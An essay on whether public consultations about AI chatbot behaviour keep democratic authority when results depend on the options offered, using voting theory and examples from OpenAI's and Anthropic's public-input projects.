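# Does Public Input on AI Behavior Keep Its Democratic Authority When the Result Depends on the Options Offered?

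## What it means for a result to depend on the options offered

Companies that build AI chatbots have to decide how the chatbots should behave, including what they help with, what they refuse, and how they talk about politics or medicine. Some companies now ask the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. Somebody has to write the questions and the possible answers. The menu is the set of options offered to the people consulted, and a result is menu-sensitive if it changes when options are added, removed, reworded or reordered while the people stay the same. Voting theorists have worried about such results since the eighteenth century, and an example with three options shows most of the difficulty.

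Suppose a developer asks 100 people how a chatbot should respond to a medically risky question, such as whether it is safe to combine two strong drugs. Option A is to answer fully, B is to answer with warnings, and C is to decline. The people rank the options like this:

- 35 people rank A first, B second and C third.
- 33 people rank B first, C second and A third.
- 32 people rank C first, A second and B third.

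All of these rankings are reasonable. The 35 care most about information and will put up with warnings to get it. The 33 want caution and prefer no answer to one without warnings. The 32 would like chatbots to stay out of medicine, but if chatbots do answer, they prefer a full answer to a hedged one, because they think hedged answers reassure people without informing them.

### A majority that goes in a circle

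In head-to-head comparisons, A beats B by 67 to 33 and B beats C by 68 to 32, but C beats A by 65 to 35. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning an option that beats every other option head to head.

Each person in the example has consistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) attributes the problem to combining them. Each person can pick out a best option, but for every option there is a majority that prefers something else. Each majority is about two to one. The cycle depends on the 32 people who dislike the half-measure. If they ranked B above A, B would beat A by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32, and the developer could adopt it.

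Suppose the developer settles the matter with two votes, the second between the winner of the first and the remaining option. The developer can do this in three ways.

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 67–33 | C beats A, 65–35 | C |
| B beats C, 68–32 | A beats B, 67–33 | A |
| C beats A, 65–35 | B beats C, 68–32 | B |

The option that enters last wins every time, so whoever sets the order picks the result without altering or miscounting any votes. This power to decide which options people vote on, and in what order, is called agenda control.

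Voting on all the options at once doesn't help much, because removing a losing option can still change the winner. Under plurality voting, each person names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins, so A wins with 35 votes to B's 33 and C's 32. But if the developer's lawyers remove B before the vote, the 33 people who favoured B choose C instead, and C beats A by 65 to 35.

Offering only two options at a time does not stop the result from depending on which options are offered. Majority rule does have an unusually strong case when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats the voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the theorem. But the proof covers only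 one pair at a time. In the example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in a fair vote with a clear majority, so whoever chooses the pair also chooses the winner.

### A voting rule that splits the majority

Menu-sensitivity doesn't need a cycle. Suppose the developer writes the warning option twice, so that B1 is an answer with a one-line warning and B2 is an answer with a long one, and leaves out the option of declining. This time the rankings are:

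- 40 people rank A first, B1 second and B2 third.
- 35 people rank B1 first, B2 second and A third.
- 25 people rank B2 first, B1 second and A third.

A wins a plurality vote with 40 votes, although 60 people rank it last. Head to head, B1 beats A by 60 to 40 and B2 by 75 to 25, so B1 is a Condorcet winner. A loses to both rivals, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, noticed that plurality voting can elect such an option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats this as the rule's most pervasive problem. If the developer deletes B2, B1 wins by 60 to 40.

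The voting rule is at fault here, not the public. Sixty people wanted a warning and disagreed only about its length, but plurality voting split their votes, so the option of no warning won.

The diagnosis above holds even if a Condorcet winner isn't always the best choice. Borda preferred a points system, which for three options gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. His standard and Condorcet's sometimes pick different winners, and theorists have not settled which is better. B1 wins by both standards, with 135 points to B2's 85 and A's 80. In the cycle, the same count gives A 102 points, B 101 and C 97, so A leads by one point even though 65 people in 100 rank it below C.

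A developer who collected only first choices could not tell these two situations apart, because both would look like a modest win for answering fully. With complete rankings, the developer could distinguish them with a few minutes of arithmetic. A better voting rule fixes the result when the majority has split its vote, but in a cycle, a majority prefers some other option no matter which one wins.

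### People whose own answers move

So far each person's ranking has stayed the same whatever the options, but real people's answers can change with the options they are offered. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* compares two versions of a question that asked American voters which one issue had mattered most to them in the 2008 presidential election. When the economy was on a list of five answers, 58% chose it. When people had to answer in their own words, 35% named it. The list also made people less likely to think of other answers. Only 8% of those offered the list gave an answer outside it, though they were free to, compared with 43% of those answering in their own words.

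Wording has similar effects. In a 2005 survey, 51% favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Question order matters too. In 2003, support for legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married ones was 45% when the question followed one about same-sex marriage, and 37% when it didn't.

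Changing an option's label can sometimes reverse the result. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether domestic policy or foreign policy was the more important focus for President Bush, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. The other half got the same question with "the war on terrorism" in place of "foreign policy", and domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. The war on terrorism was only one part of foreign policy, so a person could answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. Differing answers to the two descriptions of assisted dying are harder to explain this way.

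Psychologists call the general effect framing. *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, showed that people's preferences reversed when experimenters described the same problem in different ways, including problems about the loss of human lives. People also choose differently between a treatment and its alternatives when told it has a 10% mortality rate rather than a 90% survival rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

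This seems to carry over to judgments about AI. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of human ratings of the sort that developers use to train models. In one, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrasing of it. These percentages rest on only three pairs of requests, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

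In these data, individual raters' inconsistencies did not cancel out across the crowd. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. This is not menu-sensitivity, because the change was in who was counted, but it gives reason to doubt that a large enough sample will average the instability away.

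Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of answer that can look the same to an observer. Some people have no opinion and answer only because someone asked. For example, one rater scored the same exchange of hellos with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Better options cannot reveal an opinion that doesn't exist, but an opinion formed on the spot still gives some information about what the person cares about.

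The way options are presented does not always change the result. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people want from AI responses, listed qualities in random order and asked people how important each one was. Position in the list shifted the answers by at most 1.4 points, with no clear evidence of an order effect. So a developer has to test for these effects case by case.

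### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little room there is for a voting rule that would avoid at least the first two problems. Under the key condition in his proof, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, how a group ranks two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. If members change their rankings but each person still orders x and y as before, the group must also order x and y as before.

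Plurality voting violates this. In the earlier cycle, A had 35 first places and C had 32. If four of the people who ranked B first and C second swap those two, C has 36 first places and overtakes A, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
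- always produce a group ranking, never a cycle;
- rank x above y whenever everybody does;
- avoid having a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's;
- satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Deciding each pair of options by majority satisfies the independence condition and sometimes produces cycles. Borda's points always produce a ranking but violate independence.

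Arrow's formal condition compares different sets of preferences over a fixed menu of options, though it is commonly confused with a condition about changing the menu. Arrow himself illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the voters have been polled, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead one. In that example the menu shrinks while everyone's preferences stay the same, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it apparently does not illustrate the condition. The condition still bears on menus, because if a rule always produced a ranking, and built it from pairwise comparisons that ignored all other options, then deleting a loser would leave the remaining comparisons unchanged and the winner would still win. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee this in general without giving up one of his other conditions.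 It does not show how often real results are unstable. The political scientist William Riker nonetheless drew the sweeping conclusion from this body of work that votes cannot reveal a popular will, in the sense of something the people as a body want apart from the procedure used to find it.

Richard McKelvey's theorem concerns agenda control. Actual chatbot policies vary in several respects at once, including how much detail to give, how strongly to warn, and how soon to send the user to a doctor. One can treat each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each respect, and assume that each person prefers policies closer to their ideal point. McKelvey analysed majority voting in such spaces in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and extended the analysis to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for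 Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a policy that beats or ties every other. When there is none, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other.

The chain of votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than one they have already rejected. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, to the original cycle. D is a full answer that arrives only after a long advertisement, and all 100 people rank it immediately below A. The chatbot currently follows A. The developer proposes C, which beats A by 65 to 35, then B, which beats C by 68 to 32, and then D, which beats B by 67 to 33. Everyone has voted honestly, and the group has moved from A to D even though all 100 people prefer A.

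In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list what an agenda setter needs to be all-powerful: knowledge of everyone's preferences, voters who never vote tactically, voters who act on even the slightest preference, and freedom to add as many proposals as necessary. They also show that moving a group from a central policy to an extreme one typically takes an agenda that is impractically long or that jumps back and forth across the policy space. The setter has even less freedom when the voters' ideal points are arranged so that a policy in the middle is nearly unbeatable.

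Procedure can also limit the setter. Many parliaments vote on the existing policy last, so any proposal has to beat it in the final vote. If declining (C) were the existing policy in the original example, no agenda would produce A, but the setter could still get B by offering it alone, or keep C.

### Legitimacy, authority and weight

Suppose 65 people in the developer's consultation favor declining and 35 favor answering fully, but the developer's medical advisers think declining is a mistake because users will turn to worse sources. What the developer should do depends on what kind of authority the result has.

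If the result has weight, the developer considers it alongside the advisers' warning, and either might prevail. A decision with democratic authority, by contrast, has a claim to be followed because the people made it, even by those who think it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that authority gives reasons that come from the source of a decision and not from its content. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, those reasons also replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on, so the developer could no longer cite the advisers' objection as grounds for doing something else. Other reasons can remain in force, so a result that settled how to answer medical questions might leave legal duties unchanged. Other philosophers think authoritative decisions are just especially strong reasons. If they are right,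 authority differs less from very great weight than Raz supposed.

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision or institution that makes its rule rightful. Social scientists often use the word to describe whether people believe a regime is rightful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two senses. The moral sense is the one that matters here, because a consultation could be popular without being rightful. Whether legitimacy comes in degrees is also disputed.

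A robustness check tests whether a result is menu-sensitive by repeating or re-analysing the consultation with other reasonable menus to see whether the result stays the same. A developer who has full rankings can do much of this without new votes, by deleting each option in turn, comparing every pair, and trying another voting rule. Opinions that shift with the menu are harder to detect because somebody has to ask people again. Pew randomly assigns people to two versions of a question, so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the version.

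Such checks can miss differences in how people interpret a question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", though the two are answering different questions. A failed check also doesn't show by itself whether the reversal came from a majority cycle, a split vote, or people with no settled view, and each would give the developer a quite different reason to doubt the result.

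Suppose 100 people choose to have the chatbot answer fully when offered one reasonable set of options, but choose to have it decline when offered another. Must the developer follow either result as a decision of the people, or only give it some weight, and if so, how much?

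## How AI developers consult the public, and where the options come from

When the result of a public consultation depends on the options offered, how much weight it deserves depends partly on how the developer got it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. In both cases other people, and sometimes AI models, had to turn the public's answers into rules, and at several points they could reasonably have offered the public different options.

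### How OpenAI collected rankings

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In 2025, the company wanted to know whether the public agreed with the document, so it chose prompts (messages a user might send to a chatbot) where people could disagree about the best response. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 of these prompts, and they were not asked to read the Model Spec itself. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

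For each prompt, people ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that OpenAI published on the same data, explains where this material came from. The researchers built the prompts around twelve principles in the Model Spec on which they thought people might disagree, including fairness, empathy and how to refuse a request. In one prompt, the user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Because the prompts came from the Model Spec, someone who cared most about an issue it leaves out had little chance to say so.

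Participants could only rank responses that an AI model had written. In its original account, OpenAI says that three of the four responses were meant to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and that the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models. Hitzig and colleagues say instead that a model came up with several points of view on the ideal answer and wrote responses to match, and that the researchers then picked four at random. If the second account is right, another random draw would have given participants a different set of responses to rank.

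The criteria were a little more open. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from -10 to 10 and could write in a seventh. But nobody else saw the criteria a participant added, so only one person rated each of them.

### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

To compare the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four responses by the written rules. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed with it most on principles about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

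The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how different the four responses were. Four responses make six pairs. Suppose one response is so bad that the participants and the model always rank it last. They then agree on the three pairs that include it. If they agree on the other three only half the time, as they would by chance, they still agree on 75% of all pairs. OpenAI tried to make the responses reflect realistic opinions, which makes such a bad response less likely. Still, the same people and rules could have produced a noticeably higher or lower figure with four other responses.

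The choice of ranking model also matters. Under the Model Spec, for example, models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledges that different readings of that sentence would lead to different rankings. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preference data probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Model Spec.

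OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the document in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the wording that made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

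Participants ranked responses to particular messages, and OpenAI had to guess from those rankings which general rules they would support. Participants never saw the final proposals. Someone who prefers a blunt answer about one conspiracy theory might want bluntness about all of them, or might think that particular theory is dangerous. Two people drafting rules from the same rankings could easily write different rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misread what participants meant, and says that finding out would require asking them about the proposed change and its effects.

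OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the public's preferences against product changes already under way, its safety policy, and risks that rankings of single responses could not reveal, such as someone using a permissive rule for mass manipulation. Participants had also judged each response without having to consider trade-offs. They could favour allowing erotica, for instance, without thinking about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. It was less willing to change the rules that users and developers cannot override.

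The public's input was advisory, meaning that OpenAI could set it aside. OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal of the exercise, but conceded that a process with so many automated parts might not provide enough of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company makes changes now. Any employee can propose one, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside internal testing, new safety policies and new products. The same post presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, although the company is free to decline the public's input.

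### Anthropic's vote on principles

Two years earlier, Anthropic had let the public write some of the options. It trains its models with Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, known as a constitution. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to produce a constitution from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process.

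They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own for others to vote on. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they did not discuss the options with each other.

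The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own. Seven drew on the constitution Anthropic was already using. Others were meant to add variety, such as the statements that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. In earlier trials without these seed statements, participants were confused and often proposed things that were out of scope.

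Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made no material difference, because the final pool held 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This argument is reasonable for votes but weaker for what people wrote, because the researchers included the seeds to show participants what a suitable statement looked like. If the examples worked, they probably influenced the statements' content as well as their format.

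Moderation changed the options much more visibly. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements they judged irrelevant. They tried to rewrite unclear statements instead of deleting them. But they removed some clear ones that this kind of training could not implement, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which therefore could not have reached the constitution however popular it was.

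Participants also saw different sets of statements. On average, each voted on fewer than 40, and they had to vote on 30, or on all that were available if there were fewer, before adding one. Because participants kept adding statements, those who arrived late could vote on some that early voters never saw.

To choose the winning statements, the researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. This favours statements with broad support in both groups over those with strong support in only one. If 90% of both groups agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only 70% of the other does, it scores 0.70, even though average support across the two groups is 85%.

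Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This kept the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to qualify. The median statement scored 0.70, so more public statements would have qualified if Anthropic's constitution had been somewhat longer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

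Under this method, whether a statement is selected also depends on the other statements. With a fixed number of places, a new high-scoring statement can push out an old one whose score has not changed. A different pool of statements could also have sorted people into different groups, which would have changed the scores.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction that began "Choose the response that". They did not ask participants to choose between principles. A person could agree both that the AI should protect free speech and that it should never say anything offensive, and the trained model would have to resolve any conflict between the two. The high consensus that Huang and colleagues report is therefore partly agreement on principles that nobody had to weigh against each other.

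The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with the company's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

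Huang and colleagues wrote that they did not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy or public will", and they tried to avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the US public. But they also suggested that their project might be one of the first times the public had collectively directed a language model's behaviour. Anthropic went further in a short brief, calling the outcome a "publicly-designed AI constitution". The public wrote and voted on most of the statements, but the researchers wrote the seed statements, moderated the pool, set the cut-off and drafted the final wording.

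Anthropic's more recent *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company now wants its models to have. Its named authors are Anthropic staff and "several Claude models", and its acknowledgements list colleagues and external reviewers. Public input has come through interviews instead. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, and they answered in their own words. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses its research findings, including those from interviews, to change how Claude behaves.

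Open-ended interviews have no fixed list of answers, so similar options can't split the vote and nobody can manipulate the order of the options. But someone still has to choose the questions and decide which answers to group together, and the interviews don't establish which hope should take priority when two conflict. The participants were also Claude users who accepted an invitation, so their views may differ from those of people who avoid Claude.

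### Tests with different options

Neither OpenAI's 2025 exercise nor Collective Constitutional AI checked whether its results held with a second menu of options. Huang and colleagues left it to future researchers to test how much their methodological choices mattered. OpenAI said future work should test how its results vary with the ranking model.

The follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues came closest. They had a language model rewrite the highest-ranked response to each of 140 prompts in two ways, once using the criteria that participants had rated or written and once aiming only at general helpfulness and clarity. Then 982 people ranked the original and the two rewrites. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first study and saw only prompts they had ranked before.

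In the follow-up, many of the same people answered the same prompts but chose from a new set of responses. The researchers were testing whether a score based on the participants' criteria could predict which responses people would prefer. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the time. The follow-up cannot show whether the original rankings depended on the options offered, because the new set included only one of the original responses, the earlier winner. To test whether people's preference between two responses depends on the other options, researchers would have to include both responses in every set.

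The follow-up suggests that measures of agreement can change a lot with the options. The scores ranked pairs of responses the same way participants did about 60% of the time in the first study and about 75% of the time in the second. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the first set of responses covered a wider range of scores. The same warning applies to the 80% agreement between participants and the Model Spec, which also came from one particular set of responses.

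Both companies' researchers released their data, so outsiders can run part of a robustness check. They can delete one of OpenAI's four responses and see whether the winner changes, or move the cut-off for the public constitution and see which principles drop out. Hitzig and colleagues similarly suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of AI models still holds. But outsiders cannot use the released data to learn what people would have thought of a response they were never shown.

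Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested one menu effect by repeating every question with its two options in the opposite order. They recruited 1,649 US adults online and gave each person ten dilemmas, one for each pairing of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one dilemma, a user asks an AI to write a resignation letter after a bad day at work, with little money saved and no other job lined up. The AI can first talk through the user's finances and alternatives, which the researchers count as helpfulness, or simply write the letter, which they count as autonomy.

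On average, people made the same choice in both orders 79.3% of the time, so about one choice in five changed when the order was reversed. Some of the choices that stayed the same may also have been luck. People choosing at random would match themselves half the time, so if every change came from random choosing, about 41% of the choices would have been random.

Mitic and colleagues argue that people who switched were mostly close to indifferent between the options. People spent about nine seconds longer on the dilemmas where they switched, and the dilemmas that took longest generally had the most switching. That looks more like difficulty deciding than carelessness, since careless people tend to answer quickly. A developer could therefore treat frequent switching as a sign that people found the options nearly equal, and not read much into a narrow majority on that question.

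The researchers threw out inconsistent choices and ranked each person's values by how often each one won among the rest. Safety came first for 32.6% of people, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. The researchers then gave the same dilemmas to AI models. Neither autonomy nor helpfulness came first for any of the 23 models in the main comparison, although one or the other did for 37% of the participants.

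Mitic and colleagues address how much of this depends on the choice of five values. The majority in any single dilemma and the rate of switching are simple counts, so they don't depend on the list. The largest majority, for example, was the 74% who chose autonomy in a dilemma about satire. The finding that no model puts autonomy or helpfulness first would also hold if a sixth value were added, provided that it took weight from the existing five in proportion. But the 37% figure depends on the list. If the researchers had added privacy, some people who put autonomy first might have put privacy first instead, and some models might also have put privacy first.

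Even the simple counts depend on how the researchers turned values into dilemmas, and they wrote only one dilemma for each pair of values. Many people would call writing the resignation letter the *helpful* thing to do, and a different dilemma about helpfulness and autonomy might have produced a different majority. To test the effect of wording on the AI models, they used 21 versions of each dilemma, but the human participants saw only one. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the scenarios, and they limit their claims about what people want to the population they measured. They claim no authority to decide how any model should behave, and recommend that regulators look at whether the available models, taken together, cover the range of values that people hold.

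### Asking which options are acceptable

Some of these difficulties arise because a consultation has to produce a winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how to decide which options a society should accept at all. Any number of options can pass, including none, and someone else later chooses among those that do. Each person says which options they find acceptable and how they compare them.

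The simplest rule is a threshold rule, which accepts every option that a fixed share of people approve, such as half. Dong and colleagues proved that only threshold rules decide on each option independently of the others while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must treat all people alike, treat two options alike if everyone values them equally, and never reject an option because it gained an approval. If a developer deletes a losing option under a threshold rule, every option that passed will still pass.

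This guarantee assumes that people's approvals stay the same when the options change. If people judge responses by comparing them, adding a terrible response could make a mediocre one seem acceptable. Their approvals would then depend on which options were offered, even though the rule treats each option independently.

A threshold also doesn't protect minorities. Suppose 100 people consider four chatbot responses, and 70 find response X acceptable. The other 30 find it unacceptable and rank it last. If the threshold is one half, X passes however strongly the 30 object.

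Dong and colleagues therefore consider rules that let a minority block an option. The basic version sets aside every option that all members of a group prefer to the one they want to block. The group can block that option if its share of the population is larger than the share of the menu that remains. In the example, the group is 30% of the population, and its members all prefer every other option to X. Only X remains, which is 25% of the menu, so the group can block it.

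If the developer adds a fifth response that the 30 people like even less than X, those two responses make up 40% of the options. The group can then no longer block X, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the objectors with the people who approve of the option, instead of with everybody. The 30 objectors are equal to 43% of the 70 approvers, so they could still block X on a menu of five. If the developer added a sixth response that the objectors also liked less than X, the share needed to block X would rise to 50% and X would pass. A developer can therefore still manipulate the second rule by padding the menu, though this is harder than under the first.

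The choice of rule also makes a difference with real answers. Dong and colleagues applied their rules to 319 cases from OpenAI's data, in which participants had ranked four responses and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a majority threshold accepted a response that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto rule. In 52 cases, the basic veto rule accepted a response that fewer than half of participants approved.

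In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one response was acceptable to everybody. Marking responses as unacceptable was optional, so some people may have been counted as accepting a response only because they didn't mark it. Even so, a developer who only needs a response that people can tolerate may often find one, and a finding that people can tolerate a response would hold up better if the options changed than a claim about which response they like best.

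### When there are too many options to list

AI models can write an almost unlimited number of responses or policies, so any list short enough for people to read will leave out nearly all of them. For example, the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground, produces 16 drafts at a time, predicts how each group member would rank them, and keeps the winner. After four rounds, the members themselves rank the four winning statements. They see only 4 of the 64 drafts, and the rest are eliminated based on the system's predictions of how members would rank them.

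Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, ask what a small menu must look like for its result to hold up against all the options people did not see. They use a veto rule like the one above, but because nobody can count an unlimited set of statements, they measure each kind by how often a particular source, such as a language model, would produce it.

In their procedure, the organisers draw statements at random from the source. They then repeatedly pick a person at random to strike out the remaining statement that person likes least, until only one is left. Chooi and colleagues proved that, with enough statements, the last one is very likely to be one that no group could block by more than a small margin, even counting all the statements that were never drawn. The number of statements needed depends on the margin and on how certain the organisers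 want to be, but not on the size of the population or how many possible statements exist. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many statements.

With this method, someone has to choose the source of the options instead of the options themselves. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Even a very small minority could block the insults, because nearly everything else the model writes is better. But if the model wrote equally bad insults 40% of the time, a minority of 30% could not block them. The voters would therefore need to broadly accept the source. One suggestion is to choose members of the population at random and have a model write a statement from each person's point of view, so that common opinions produce more of the options.

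Random drawing also helps with near-duplicates, which caused the split vote between short and long warnings in the earlier example. Some voting rules guarantee that adding an exact copy of an option makes no difference, but the guarantee fails if some people rank the copies even slightly differently, and AI models often produce near-copies. Under the veto rule, similar statements need no correction, because their number is supposed to reflect how common that kind of statement is.

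Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them, and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule then picked a winner using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers checked whether a group could have blocked that winner if all 100 people and all 100 statements had been included.

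A veto-based rule nearly always picked a statement that no group could have blocked. Plurality voting did worst on most topics, and on all six it did worse on average than picking a statement at random. This suggests that a better voting rule can make a result depend much less on which options happen to be offered. The researchers tested only whether the winner was still acceptable by their standard, not whether the same statement would win each time. Simulated people may also be more consistent than real ones. In the study by Mitic and colleagues, real people changed one answer in five when the order of two options changed.

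The guarantee also depends on drawing the options at random. A sponsor who picks 20 statements by hand, or has a model write a few that seem balanced, doesn't get that guarantee. In another test, Chooi and colleagues had a language model write a common-ground statement instead of choosing an existing one. This worked fairly well for a mixed population, but when all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statements became much easier to block, and some did worse than a random choice. More information about the voters helped, but even with descriptions of them, the model did about ten times worse than the veto-based rule.

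## The view that unstable results express no popular will

William Riker thought that nobody can learn what the people want from a vote whose result depends on the options offered or the voting rule, and that nobody can be sure which votes those are. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked two claims that he called populism, that what the people want as a body ought to be policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Riker had once believed this himself, and the economist Pierre Lemieux quotes him as saying that it took him twenty years of thinking about Arrow's theorem and related work to give it up (*Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, 2021, a sympathetic review for the Cato Institute).

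### The argument step by step

Riker began by noting that many voting rules seem fair but can pick different winners from the same rankings. He retold a case in which scientists had to choose among sets of spacecraft trajectories. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) reports that two voting methods picked one set, two others picked a second, and plurality voting would have picked a third. The scientists' rankings were the same each time, and nothing in them settled which method was right.

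Riker argued that a group can't establish the popular will just by agreeing on a rule and accepting whatever wins, because people can manipulate any reasonable rule, either by changing the options or by voting insincerely. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) gives the example of nine people going to a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five are from a business school and like beer best. The other four are theologians who don't drink alcohol and like coffee best. The group uses Borda's points system, so with six drinks a first place earns five points and a last place none.

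Coffee wins by 40 points to 25 when the menu has six drinks and beer is the only alcoholic one. The organizer wants alcohol, so he adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business people rank these just below beer and above coffee, while the theologians rank them at the bottom, below beer. Beer now wins by 61 to 56. If the theologians realize what the organizer is doing, they can make coffee win again by pretending to prefer vodka to beer.

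| Menu | Theologians' rankings | Coffee | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six drinks | Sincere | 40 | 25 |
| Ten drinks | Sincere | 56 | 61 |
| Ten drinks | Strategic | 56 | 45 |

Nobody's taste in drinks changes. Majority votes between pairs of drinks would prevent this trick, since beer beats every other drink by at least five to four. But pairwise voting allows the trick in the chatbot example, where majority preferences formed a cycle and whoever set the order of the votes chose the winner. Riker thought such cycles were nearly universal in politics and that people seldom noticed them, though later researchers dispute how common they are.

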